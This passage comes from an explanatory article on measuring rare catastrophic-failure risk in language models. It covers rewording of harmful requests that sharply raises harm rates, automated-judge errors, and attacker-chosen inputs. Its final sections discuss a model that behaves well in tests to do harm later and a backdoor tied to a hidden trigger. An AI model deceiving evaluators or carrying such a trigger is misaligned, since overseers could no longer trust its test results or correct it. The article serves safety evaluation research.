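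Simulation alone can't measure very small failure probabilities. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing conversations in which failures are more likely and then correcting the estimate for that choice, but they haven't yet shown that this works. The method is importance sampling applied to inputs instead of answers.

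### What can move an estimate

Small changes in wording can have enormous effects. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 harmless-looking ways without changing the meaning. The table shows their estimates for a request about how to spread xenophobic attitudes.

| Model | Chance of harm, original wording | Chance of harm, worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
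| Phi-4 | 0.000093% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000013% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

If users chose among Phi-4's 25 rewordings equally often, the worst one alone would make the average risk at least 0.76%, about 8,000 times the estimate for the original. The smallest figures are uncertain because the researchers had only 10,000 direct samples per request to check them. But direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harm after far fewer samples, so the overall pattern is probably real. An estimate of rare-failure risk for one wording is therefore nearly useless as an estimate for the same request across wordings.

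Averaging over many wordings of a request helps in estimating risk. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to predict, fairly accurately, the highest risks among the other 70%. This was easier than predicting the risk of new questions, because the random split could put rewordings of the same request in both groups.

The choice of prompts matters just as much in the RareTrap experiments. Eshra and colleagues used a second language model to generate their random prompts, and changing that model changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100. For one Nemotron model, the estimated chance of a runaway answer was 54.5% with one set of prompts and 0.93% with another. Because the prompts are strings of random tokens that few users would type, they describe their estimates as controlled comparisons between models, not predictions of what will happen in use.

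Automated judges add errors that grow more serious as failures become rarer. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million requests, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. The judge will flag about 101 answers per million, of which 100 are harmless, so the estimate will be about 100 times too high. A judge that misses half the harmful answers makes the estimate only two times too low, which is tolerable when most methods are accurate only to within a factor of three or ten. A judge that can't recognise one kind of harm is worse, because no amount of sampling will reveal the omission. Reichherzer and colleagues avoided the problem in their password example because a simple program could recognise the failure, but few catastrophes are so easy to define.

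### Which threats an estimate covers

An estimate of tail risk is most useful for failures that happen by chance. If a model has a small probability of giving a terrible answer to an ordinary request, the estimate shows how often to expect one at a given volume of use. It also covers unusual natural inputs, as long as the test distribution includes them about as often as they occur in use.

It can cover moderate changes in use as well. If a new distribution *D′* makes no input more than *c* times as likely as it was under *D*, then

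$$P_{D'}(\text{failure})\;\le\; c\,P_D(\text{failure})$$

In the earlier example of the two drugs, *c* is 1,000, so a failure rate of one in a billion can rise to at most one in a million. A developer who expects changes of this size can require a failure rate 1,000 times lower in advance.

The same formula shows why the estimate gives almost no assurance against an attacker. If ordinary users have a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of typing a certain 100-word prompt, an attacker who sends it every time makes it 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely, and the limit on the failure rate becomes meaningless. Developers can do better by estimating the risk under the attacker's own method. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a team of testers as a random process that produces inputs, and estimating how likely that process is to find a failure even if it hasn't found one yet. That probability measures how much work an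 attack takes, but it stops being accurate once the attacker thinks of a better method.

The hardest case is a model that behaves well in tests in order to do harm later. The center argues that even a very good deceiver will occasionally mistake a test for real use, so its probability of catastrophic behaviour in tests should be higher than an honest model's, though still tiny. Even an inaccurate estimate would be enough if it detected that the model acts catastrophically under some conditions. Sampling is unlikely to detect this, since the model may act catastrophically in only one of a trillion tests.

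A hidden trigger would be harder still to sample. If a model failed only when its input contained the two prime factors of RSA-2048, random digits would trigger the failure with a probability below one in 10⁶⁰⁰. That risk is negligible under random inputs, so a developer who looked only at the size of the estimate would release the model. If somebody then published the factors, the probability of failure could rise to nearly 1. To catch such a model, the developer would have to treat any sign of deliberate catastrophic behaviour as a reason to stop, however small the estimate.
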